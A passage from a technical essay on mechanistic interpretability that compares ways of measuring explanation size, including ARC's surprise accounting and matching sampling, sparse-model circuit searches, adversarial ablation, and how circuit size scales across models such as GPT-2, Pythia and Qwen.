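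That figure depends on which circuits count as possible. ARC assumes that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If each gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs, noticing the final OR would add 4 bits, as would each of the seven matching pairs, and the same explanation would total 4 + 15 + 28 = 47 bits. If the circuit came from a factory that always builds one half as the negation of the other, the pattern would be no surprise. The circuit alone doesn't determine which set of possible circuits to use.

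ARC judges whether an explanation is good enough by comparing its total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. This works for the circuit because its designer chose one half at random and made the other half its negation, so there is no further structure to find, except by accident. By the same comparison, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. But applying the comparison to a trained network requires estimating how much optimisation the training did.

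### Surprise in trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies the method to tiny networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The difference between its two logits is a weighted difference of the two numbers, with weights that depend on which of six regions the input falls in.

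| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 parameters, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of the two weights is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That the two weights agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 |

From these facts one can calculate the error rate almost exactly, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC defines full understanding as a total no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. ARC counts one bit for each sign and each comparison, as if both outcomes had been equally likely, so the total still depends on an arbitrary choice of what else was possible.

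This analysis checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with depth. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a network with 32 parameters, and thinks it more or less understands that network. It has not done the same for a network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do (for example, keeping track of the largest number so far), but most of the others have dense connections. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but still couldn't calculate why the trained network reaches 95.3%.

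Surprise accounting is easier to game than a proof. An analyst can leave out coincidences that an explanation relies on, or choose a collection of alternatives that makes them look likely. Someone who tries a thousand patterns and reports the one that fits should arguably add about 10 bits for the search, but the circuit example leaves these bits out. An explanation may also omit a part that cancels the one it cites, because the analyst assumes there is no such part until someone points it out. ARC accepts this and hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the conclusions robust.

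### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC now mostly uses a different test, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced in November 2025. If we understand a network, we should be able to estimate its average output from the weights at least as accurately as someone who spends the same amount of computation running it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that this is always possible with a suitable explanation, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. For an error tolerance ε, an estimate has to satisfy

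computing time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the model

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the model's output

which is what one gets from 1/ε² random samples. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 samples give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate from the weights would have to do as well at the same cost, on average over many similar networks so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

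The benefit would be greatest for rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately from about a million runs and multiply the results.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could read it out. ARC closed this loophole by splitting the input into two parts and asking for the average over one part with the other fixed at random. If the fixed part has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, too many to write down in an explanation that can be at most roughly as long as the network.

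A second rule is that the estimate has to be "mechanistic". Otherwise sampling itself would pass the test, which is to match sampling. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, an explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator may count those outputs only for the 100 inputs tried and must keep 0 for the rest, so it gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It therefore can't assume that a model that behaved well in testing will behave well on other inputs. But in June 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so whether an estimator qualifies is still a matter of judgement.

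The test also does almost nothing to limit an explanation's size. ARC expects that explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm has to use them. A good result would therefore show that an explanation is useful for prediction, but not that it identifies a few important parts of the network.

### Random networks and trained ones

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published a result for neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random, untrained weights.

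Their method calculates a summary of each layer's activations from the summary of the previous layer's, without running the network on any input. For example, a common kind of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 0.40, which can be calculated without sampling. The method also tracks how neurons vary together, and can add finer corrections (called higher-order cumulants) for greater accuracy.

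For the same number of operations in networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order corrections. Wu and colleagues proved that, at a fixed depth, the advantage grows in proportion to the width for a class of simple activation functions and small enough error tolerances. They also tested the method on rare outputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error under 30%. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than 1 in 5,695.

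These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has optimised the code. Counting operations can also invite cheating. When ARC announced a public contest to improve the method, it warned that the tool for counting operations was "definitely hackable". The second phase banned all calculation outside that tool.

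The contest also confirmed that depth is a problem. Its first phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the networks in the second phase wider and shallower, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

A bigger limitation for judging explanations is that these networks are untrained. The explanation that the principle allows for is empty here, and the method works because random weights produce nearly bell-shaped activations. Training can create the higher-order structure that the method ignores. ARC plans to record this structure as training adds it, even if producing the record takes as much computation as the training itself. It doesn't want to rely on the finished weights, because cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble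 a program so thoroughly that nobody could work out its structure from the result. But the same ARC researcher wrote that the organisation did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and putting it into a usable form.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* estimates the probability of very rare outputs. Methods that extrapolate from the model's activations did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which favors inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias, did better still. It requires a way to find those inputs but no explanation of how the model works, so for now the best estimates for language models come without an explanation.

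## What happens when a small circuit is the target

Most search methods rank a model's parts by importance and keep the highest-ranked ones. Some researchers instead optimise directly for a small circuit with a good score. This gives much smaller circuits, but a strong enough optimiser can also find circuits that score well for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

### Weight-sparse models

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI aimed for small circuits both when training models and when searching them. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to choose whether to close a string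 with a single or a double quotation mark.

The units were very small. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes one of the numbers in the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. To find a circuit, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c is the penalty per node. Nodes that are off output their average over the training text. The result is the smallest circuit the search can find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

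In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model that predict Python code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Its circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

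Part of the 16-fold difference may come from counting edges, because a sparse model has fewer nonzero weights among any given set of nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from a trained vision model and found that its circuits then had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights but, on average, slightly more nodes. This may not hold for models trained to be sparse. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication on small language models, counted nodes and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

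Other evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on finding small circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to describe when individual weights matter across all the training text, then checked the descriptions on new text. This worked for 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5 to 9% in two dense ones. However, Gao and colleagues say sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, and don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier.

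Gao and colleagues ran the circuit search 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task, and the results improved dramatically over these runs. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits, because the circuits were often badly calibrated. Suppose a circuit always favours the right answer by a logit difference of 0.5. With two possible answers, this gives a probability of 62% and a loss of 0.47, which is far above the target. Multiplying the logits by four raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target without any change to the rest of the circuit. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

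### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori tested whether this kind of search finds what a model really does. In one task, a model trained on simple stories has to continue text such as "when Leo ran home," with "he" or "she", using five male and five female names. Drori then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There is no reason for a model to have learned this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05, or a probability above 95%.

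A circuit for the real task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. But someone who saw only the 30-node circuit and its score would conclude that the model had learned the nonsense rule.

The formula for the number of bits needed to name a subset shows how this can happen. If a model has 10,000 nodes, choosing 30 of them takes

log₂ (10,000 choose 30) ≈ 291 bits

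Writing down the nonsense rule takes 41 bits, far fewer than the 291 needed to specify a circuit. Naming two words from a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's takes 31 bits, and stating which word follows each of the ten names takes another 10. If every circuit had an independent 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of following the rule, about 2²⁵⁰ of the 2²⁹¹ possible circuits would follow it. Circuits aren't independent random draws, so this doesn't prove that such a circuit exists. But the choice of nodes can hold much more information than the rule contains, so the rule may come from the search and not from the model.

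The same problem applies to the circuit for the real task. Choosing 10 nodes out of 10,000 takes 111 bits, which is more than enough to specify which of two words follows each name. The model's behaviour gives us good reason to think it has learned about "he" and "she", but the small size of the circuit does not. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar searches of networks with random weights found subnetworks that did well on image tasks.

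### How the circuit can differ from the model

Even for real tasks, Drori found that the circuits often worked differently from the intact model. In one pronoun circuit, a single attention head carried the information about the name to the end of the sentence. In the intact model, this head attends strongly to the name, but the search had removed the nodes that compute where it attends, so in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value nodes fired strongly on names and very weakly on everything else. The circuit therefore leaves out a large part of the mechanism, how the model finds the name.

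Some nodes also changed their meaning. In one circuit, a node separated questions from statements, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. Anyone who labelled the node by looking at the circuit would have misjudged its role in the model.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters the next component, also makes small circuits look better. Suppose the final stream in the intact model has length 10, with 3 of that pointing towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces the 3 to 0.3. If a circuit's final stream has length 1, with 0.6 pointing towards the right answer, rescaling leaves the 0.6 unchanged, so the circuit has twice the effect with a fifth of the contribution. Drori prevented this by reusing the intact model's scaling factors in the circuits,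 which then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

The most worrying result came from a variant of the Mary-and-John task. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", which refers to Leo. The prompts in the search always had one male and one female name, so two rules gave the same answers:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that does not match the second name.

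The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The intact model got 89% of the mixed prompts right and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would. So searches with identical settings produced circuits that passed the same test but behaved very differently on new prompts.

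Saving the scaling factors improved the results on same-gender prompts for this model but worsened them for a smaller one. Saving them removes only one of the ways a circuit can look better than it should.

Drori used zero ablation after finding that it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so their circuits may have these problems to a lesser degree. Drori attributes the problems to the search method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea.

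At least one of the OpenAI circuits also led to a correct prediction about the intact model. In the circuit for closing nested lists, the model measures nesting depth by averaging over all the preceding text. If it really does this, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that the intact sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence for the explanation than the number of nodes, because the search did not require the circuit to predict errors on long lists.

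### Shrinking a circuit by retraining

Senthil Kumar leaves the choice of architecture alone and retrains an existing model to carry one behaviour through fewer edges. The method, published in August 2026, repeats three steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by importance and cut the least important ones, starting with 30% at a time.
2. Train an adapter, a small set of adjustments to the weights, until the circuit's output probabilities are close to those of the original model.
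3. Keep the cut if accuracy is within five percentage points of the original and the model's predictions on other text are not much worse. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested this retraining on four tasks in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the one found by the best standard search on the original model. The average reduction was 8.1-fold. It was about 18-fold for the Mary-and-John task and for repeated sequences, 5-fold for subject-verb agreement and 3-fold for docstrings. Without the retraining, the same search gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so the reduction comes almost entirely from changing the weights.

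Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. For 11 of them, no smaller subset passed, so they are exactly minimal. Seven others had one to three unnecessary edges, and the remaining one had 12 edges when 3 were enough.

"Exactly minimal" means that nothing can be dropped from this circuit in this retrained model, though a smaller circuit for the task may still exist. Senthil Kumar also tried training the choice of edges and the adapter together. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, this found a circuit that met the same limits with 5 edges, compared with 58 for the main method. Joint training found no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but its successes show that circuit size depends heavily on the training method.

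### Whose circuit is it?

GPT-2 small needs 256 edges for the Mary-and-John task, while its retrained copy needs 58 to reach similar accuracy. The adapter has moved the work that passed through the other edges into the remaining components, and an edge count doesn't measure what happens inside components.

The count also leaves out the adapter, which has 2.36 million parameters in GPT-2 small. Naming 256 edges out of 2,041 takes about 1,110 bits and naming 58 takes about 380, so the smaller circuit saves about 730 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, describing the adapter takes about 19 million bits. This omission may not matter to someone explaining the retrained copy, since the adapter is part of that model, but someone explaining the original would need to know what the adapter changed.

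Senthil Kumar made several checks of how well the small circuits describe the original models:

- **Edges.** A typical small circuit lay entirely inside the circuit that a standard search found in the original model. For a random set of edges of the same size, the expected overlap was 8%.
- **Answers.** The small circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts (the median over all runs).
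- **Errors.** Given one prompt that the original model got wrong and one that it got right, the small circuit was less confident on the wrong one 89% of the time. A circuit from the original model with the same number of edges managed 65%, but one of full size managed 98%.
- **Known heads.** The circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It leaves out three of the eight backup name movers.

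These checks suggest that the retraining concentrates the behaviour in connections that already mattered, but they don't show that those connections still have the same function. In a further test, Senthil Kumar changed the signal that determines which name the name movers avoid, and checked whether the answer flipped, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. The answer flipped 93% of the time in the small circuit, 74% in a larger circuit from the original model, and 65% in the original model itself.

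The 93% is good evidence that the small circuit uses the published mechanism. But it also follows that mechanism much more closely than the original model does, perhaps because the original has other routes to the answer. A reader who took the small circuit as a description of GPT-2 small would therefore think it simpler than it is. (Senthil Kumar warns that the circuits' different sizes may also affect these percentages.)

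The retraining is specific to the chosen behaviour. After it concentrated the Mary-and-John task, a standard search on the intact retrained model found a circuit for that task 16 times smaller than before, while the circuits for the other three tasks typically stayed the same size. A developer could in principle use such training to make one audited behaviour look simple without making the rest of the model easier to understand. The retraining also raised the models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text by a median of 9%.

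Retraining can change the circuit's size eightfold, so the size describes a particular set of weights rather than the task. For the original model, the small circuit is best treated as a list of connections to investigate first.

### Requiring every set to work

The usual test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so a search can pass it by choosing removals whose effects happen to cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter rule for their parameter subcomponents. The output should stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is removed, wholly or partly, not just when all of them are removed completely.

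An explanation might cite only the first of three parts that, like those in Niels and Iván's toy model, contribute +4, +3 and −3 to the right answer's logit.

| What happens to the uncited parts | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 4 | 0 |
| Both go | 4 | 0 |
| Only the +3 part goes | 1 | −3 |
| Only the −3 part goes | 7 | +3 |

The usual test compares the first two rows and finds nothing wrong. The new rule also includes the last two, so it treats the +3 and −3 parts as important. (This is different from the errors that cancel in causal scrubbing's average loss, because here the cancellation happens within a single prediction.)

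Nobody can test every combination of thousands of parts, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample them. They multiply each subcomponent by

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is its estimated importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays. One with g = 0 can stay, go or keep any fraction of its strength, depending on r. They choose r in two ways. Random masks draw it uniformly. Adversarial masks come from an algorithm that adjusts r step by step to push the output as far as possible from the original model's. In the example, random masks change the logit by 1 on average, and the adversary can change it by 3.

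They train the decomposition with both kinds of mask because random masks alone are too weak a test. With many parts, a random mask rarely hits the worst combination, and in their earlier experiments an adversary could still badly damage decompositions trained only with random masks.

The stricter rule also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. Without it, a decomposition could have one component per input, each giving the right output on its own input and supposedly irrelevant on the others. This decomposition would pass the usual test even though it is only a lookup table. It fails under the stricter rule because adding the components for other inputs would change the output.

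### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues use the sentence "The princess lost her crown" to show how much the rule affects circuit size. Their 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction twice, once with the sampled masks and once without.

| | Search without random or adversarial masks | Search with both |
|---|---|---|
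| Subcomponents in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" from the circuit | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Under random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Under adversarial masks | under 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two plausible paths. One passes the information that "princess" is female on to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and predicts a pronoun. The same subcomponents also give the right answer for "The lady lost her crown." The two paths match the strongest paths in the larger circuit almost exactly, so they are not an artifact of the search.

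An adversary that changes only the subcomponents outside the small circuit can make the prediction disappear, so it would be wrong to conclude from the circuit that they don't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this happens because the six subcomponents in the circuit don't suppress other computations that lead to different words. The six are a reasonable place to start when looking for what mainly favours "her", but they would be a bad basis for claiming that nothing else in the model affects the answer.

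The larger circuit also describes the model imperfectly. It gives "her" a probability of 1.000, while the model gives 0.586, because the search required a good score for "her" and not a match with the model's probabilities. The circuit's size also depends on the adversary, which took only four steps per update. Against a stronger adversary, the search might have needed more than 150 subcomponents.

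Across the whole model, the decomposition marks an average of 205 subcomponents as important at each position, out of 9,972 in use. Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary change the rest and measured the KL divergence from the original model.

| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over all tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model does much worse than that, which means it assigns high probability to wrong tokens. After 20 steps, its text still makes some sense. A claim that a circuit withstands adversarial ablation therefore means little unless it states how much optimization the adversary used.

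### When the adversary is too strong

Training against a stronger adversary could keep the divergence low, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits it isn't using on a given input still add a little noise to the output. This noise is random, so it mostly cancels.

Suppose 200 unused parts each change a logit by 0.3, with 100 raising it and 100 lowering it. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, and random masks typically change it by about 1.2, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the logit by 30. Under the strict rule, an explanation would have to cite all 200, although none of them does anything useful on this input. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues have the same difficulty with small errors.

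Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of text, which lets the adversary find systematic flaws but makes coincidences harder to exploit. The signs of random noise differ between inputs, so removals that make the noise add up on one input won't do so on most others. But if two parts contribute +3 and −3 on every input, removing the same one does damage across the whole batch.

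They don't have a satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals someone might realistically make. For example, an engineer who deletes the subcomponents that matter for biology would want the model's answers on other subjects to stay the same. Such an edit is very unlikely to line up with the noise on some unrelated input, and if it did, only the model's output on that input would get worse. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who worries about one rare input on which the model behaves dangerously, since this adversary tends to miss flaws that affect only one input.

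### Cheaper controls

Most circuit searches don't use an adversary, but several simpler checks would catch some of the same problems.

The most common check is to compare the circuit with random ones of the same size. Khadka, whose method trains an agent to find circuits, includes this among the checks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Circuits sometimes fail this check. In one experiment in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, freezing 70% of the model kept its text coherent, and it made no difference whether the other 30% was chosen using a circuit or at random. But passing is weak evidence when the circuit comes from a strong search. For example, Drori's 30 nodes for the nonsense task would almost certainly do better than 30 random nodes.

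Senthil Kumar used a harder comparison, replacing each head that feeds the output with another head from the same layer. Accuracy fell to chance or below for 30 of the 32 circuits. This shows that the particular heads matter to the circuit, but it doesn't show that the original model uses them in the same way.

A nonsense task measures what the search can achieve without help from what the model has learned. The researcher scrambles the answers, runs the same search with the same amount of tuning, and reports both circuit sizes. If the real task needs as many nodes as the nonsense one, the circuit's size is no evidence that the model contains the mechanism. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a nonsense circuit also has to produce words to which the model assigns very low probability. This could explain some of the gap between 10 and 30 nodes in Drori's experiment, so a better test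 would use several nonsense tasks, including some whose answers are ordinary continuations.

Testing on a different kind of prompt would have exposed the circuits that used the wrong pronoun rule, but testing on more prompts of the same kind would not. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks, which gave 1,680 results. Among circuits of the same size from the same method, the more faithful one sometimes did worse on held-out tests, so choosing by faithfulness would have rejected a better circuit that the search had already found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which circuits did poorly on prompts chosen to make them fail. A circuit's answers should be compared with the model's own answers, including its mistakes, because a circuit that got every same-gender prompt right would misdescribe a model that gets 81% of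 them right.

Drori's circuits were larger with the normalisation frozen, but the smaller circuits found without freezing had reached the same loss only because the normalisation amplified them. Freezing prevents this and takes only one extra run of the intact model on each batch, to record the scaling factors. For the same reason, it would help to report a circuit's loss before any rescaling of its logits.

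Repeating the search from different starting points shows whether the result is stable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. If both reproduce the behaviour and the overlap is close to zero, neither is the only explanation. Senthil Kumar's circuits for the Mary-and-John task had a median overlap of 0.53 between runs, far above chance. However, repeated searches can also find the same wrong circuit, and many of Drori's runs settled on the same wrong rule. Directly comparing each node's activations in the circuit and in the intact model could help reveal such errors. Drori noticed this way that the supposed question detector did not detect questions.

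## Comparing models of different sizes

Suppose a behaviour uses exactly 50 of the 46,080 neurons and attention channels in GPT-2 small, and exactly 50 of the 630,784 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Whether the larger model needs a larger explanation depends on how we measure the explanation's size.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Components cited | 50 | 50 |
| Share of the model's components | 0.11% | 0.008% |
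| Bits to name the components | 560 | 750 |
| Bits to send their weights, if all 50 are neurons | 615,000 | 4.3 million |

From GPT-2 small to the larger model, the count stays the same, the share becomes 14 times smaller, and naming the components takes a third more bits. The last row, which is for a reader who doesn't have the model, grows sevenfold because a neuron in the larger model has three lists of 3,584 weights, while one in GPT-2 small has two lists of 768 weights and a bias.

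If the share stayed at 0.11% instead, the explanation of the larger model would cite about 680 components, and naming them would take 7,700 bits. So a circuit that makes up the same percentage of both models is a much larger explanation in the larger one, and an explanation can grow even as its percentage falls. The count matters most to someone who has to inspect every component in the explanation, while the share only indicates how much of the model they can skip.

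### Twelve models, one method

Oskin applied his method to twelve language models from other developers, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The number of components that carry 90% of a prediction (measured against the net total) ranged from 31 to 330. This count tends to rise with model size, but much more slowly, varying 10.6-fold across a 56-fold range of sizes. Size is also a poor predictor of the count for any particular model. Three models with about a billion parameters had counts of 76, 101 and 208, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B had a count of only 162.

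Oskin notes that the share of components used falls from about 0.2% in GPT-2 to a few hundredths of a percent in the largest models. He suggests that larger models are more concentrated, but says twelve models are too few to support a curve. The decline also depends heavily on GPT-2. Mistral 7B is nearly 20 times larger than SmolLM2 360M, but both use about 0.05% of their components (330 of 589,824 and 60 of 112,640, respectively).

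The three Qwen 2.5 models make a cleaner comparison because they come from the same developer and have similar designs.

| Median for one prediction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components that carry 90% | 71 | 132 | 191 |
| Their share of the model | 0.051% | 0.045% | 0.030% |
| Bits to name them | 870 | 1,650 | 2,500 |
| Components found by tracing inputs back to the bottom layer | 2,406 | 4,076 | 8,602 |
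| Their share of the model | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Top components whose removal changes the prediction | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Components that suffice to produce it | 4 | 3 | 2 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the total number of components grows 4.6-fold. The traced-back set grows nearly as much, 3.6-fold, while the set that carries 90% grows 2.7-fold. The number of components whose removal changes the prediction stays nearly constant, and the sufficient set shrinks. In this family, whether explanations grow with the model, stay about the same size or shrink depends on what the explanation is supposed to do.

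The finding that sufficient sets shrink as models grow is the weakest of these results. The search found a set for 131 of 150 predictions in GPT-2, but for only 32 of 60 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The predictions where it failed may well be the ones that need more components, in which case leaving them out would make the larger model look simpler than it is.

Differences between training runs are another problem. Oskin also trained several copies of one model, with GPT-2 small's architecture, that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. The 90% count ranged from 45 to 107 across these runs, a factor of 2.4, almost as much as the difference between Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 7B. The function inside each neuron also mattered. The main copy needed 53 components with the standard function (GELU) and 32 with a simpler one (ReLU). Of the twelve outside models, only OPT 125M uses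 ReLU, and it has the lowest count, 31, compared with 81 for GPT-2, which is the same size. Comparing one small model with one large one can't separate such effects from the effect of size.

### Edges kept in five Pythia models

Pythia is a series of open models of different sizes, all trained on the same text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched five of them for the circuit that copies a token from earlier in a sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should continue with D. The search tests each edge in turn and removes it if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. The table shows one circuit per model.

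| Model | Edges in the graph | Share kept | Edges kept (approx.) | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 0.50 |

Repeating the search with rarer and more common words gave similar shares, from 29 to 32% in the smallest model and from 2.5 to 3.2% in the largest. The share falls about 12-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of edges rises about fivefold.

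The share of edges in a circuit falls in larger models partly because each component can receive input from every component in the layers below, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Pythia-70m has 54 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), and Pythia-1.4b has 408. Suppose a circuit always includes a third of the components, each with ten incoming edges. The small model's circuit has 180 edges, or 14% of its graph, and the large model's has 1,360, or 1.7%. The share of edges falls eightfold, although the share of components and the number of inputs to each are unchanged. A model with more parameters can also have a smaller graph. Pythia-1b's graph is an eighth the size of Pythia-410m's because it has fewer layers and heads.

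Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have graphs of the same size, so graph size doesn't distort this comparison. The larger model's circuit has fewer edges, but it is also less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.50 instead of 0.29. The researchers chose each model's threshold by weighing circuit size against divergence. The threshold for Pythia-1.4b was 2.5 times higher, which is one step on the grid of values they tried. They report that moving one step changes a circuit's size by a factor of about two to three. The larger model's circuit is smaller by a factor of only about 1.7, so it could turn out to be the larger circuit if both models used the same threshold.

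These circuits therefore preserve different amounts of their models' behaviour. To compare them at equal fidelity, one would add edges to the Pythia-1.4b circuit until its divergence reached 0.29, then count the edges. The smallest model is hard to include in any such comparison because it gets only 30 to 67% of the sequences right, while the other four get at least 93%.

A single circuit also describes less of what the larger models can do. When the researchers repeated the search with new words of similar frequency, two circuits shared 80% of their combined edges in Pythia-70m but only 39% in Pythia-1.4b. Edges that appeared for every kind of word made up 66% of all edges found in the smallest model and 15% in the largest. If an explanation has to cover alternative working circuits as well as the first, it may grow faster with model size than the table suggests.

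Very low percentages can also make a circuit sound smaller than it is. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues used a method called edge pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, and found circuits with less than 0.04% of its edges that evaluate Boolean expressions. This showed that circuit searches could run on a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. But CodeLlama-13B has about 3.9 million edges, counting three inputs per head, so 0.04% of them is about 1,550 edges, compared with 13 in GPT-2 small.

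### Counting attention heads

Results for induction heads, which continue text that has appeared before, seem at first to suggest that circuit size stays constant as models grow. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters, though the largest model uses only about 1 billion of its parameters on each token. Xu picked out heads that attend to the right earlier position, set their output to zero, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

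The number of heads counted depends on how strongly a head has to attend to that position. In Pythia 1B, requiring 50 times the attention expected by chance gives three heads, which account for 94% of the effect. Requiring 30 times gives six, and 10 times gives 11. Changing this threshold in one model is therefore enough to produce the whole reported range of 3 to 11 heads. The three largest models also had baseline scores of only 1 to 5% on the artificial sequences, so removing the heads could not lower them by much. And since the experiment tests whether the heads are necessary, it does not show how many other components the behaviour needs.

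In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) got much larger numbers for some models by removing heads one after another until each model had lost 80% of its performance.

| Model | Heads removed, induction | Heads removed, Mary-and-John task |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 22 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 28 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 1 |

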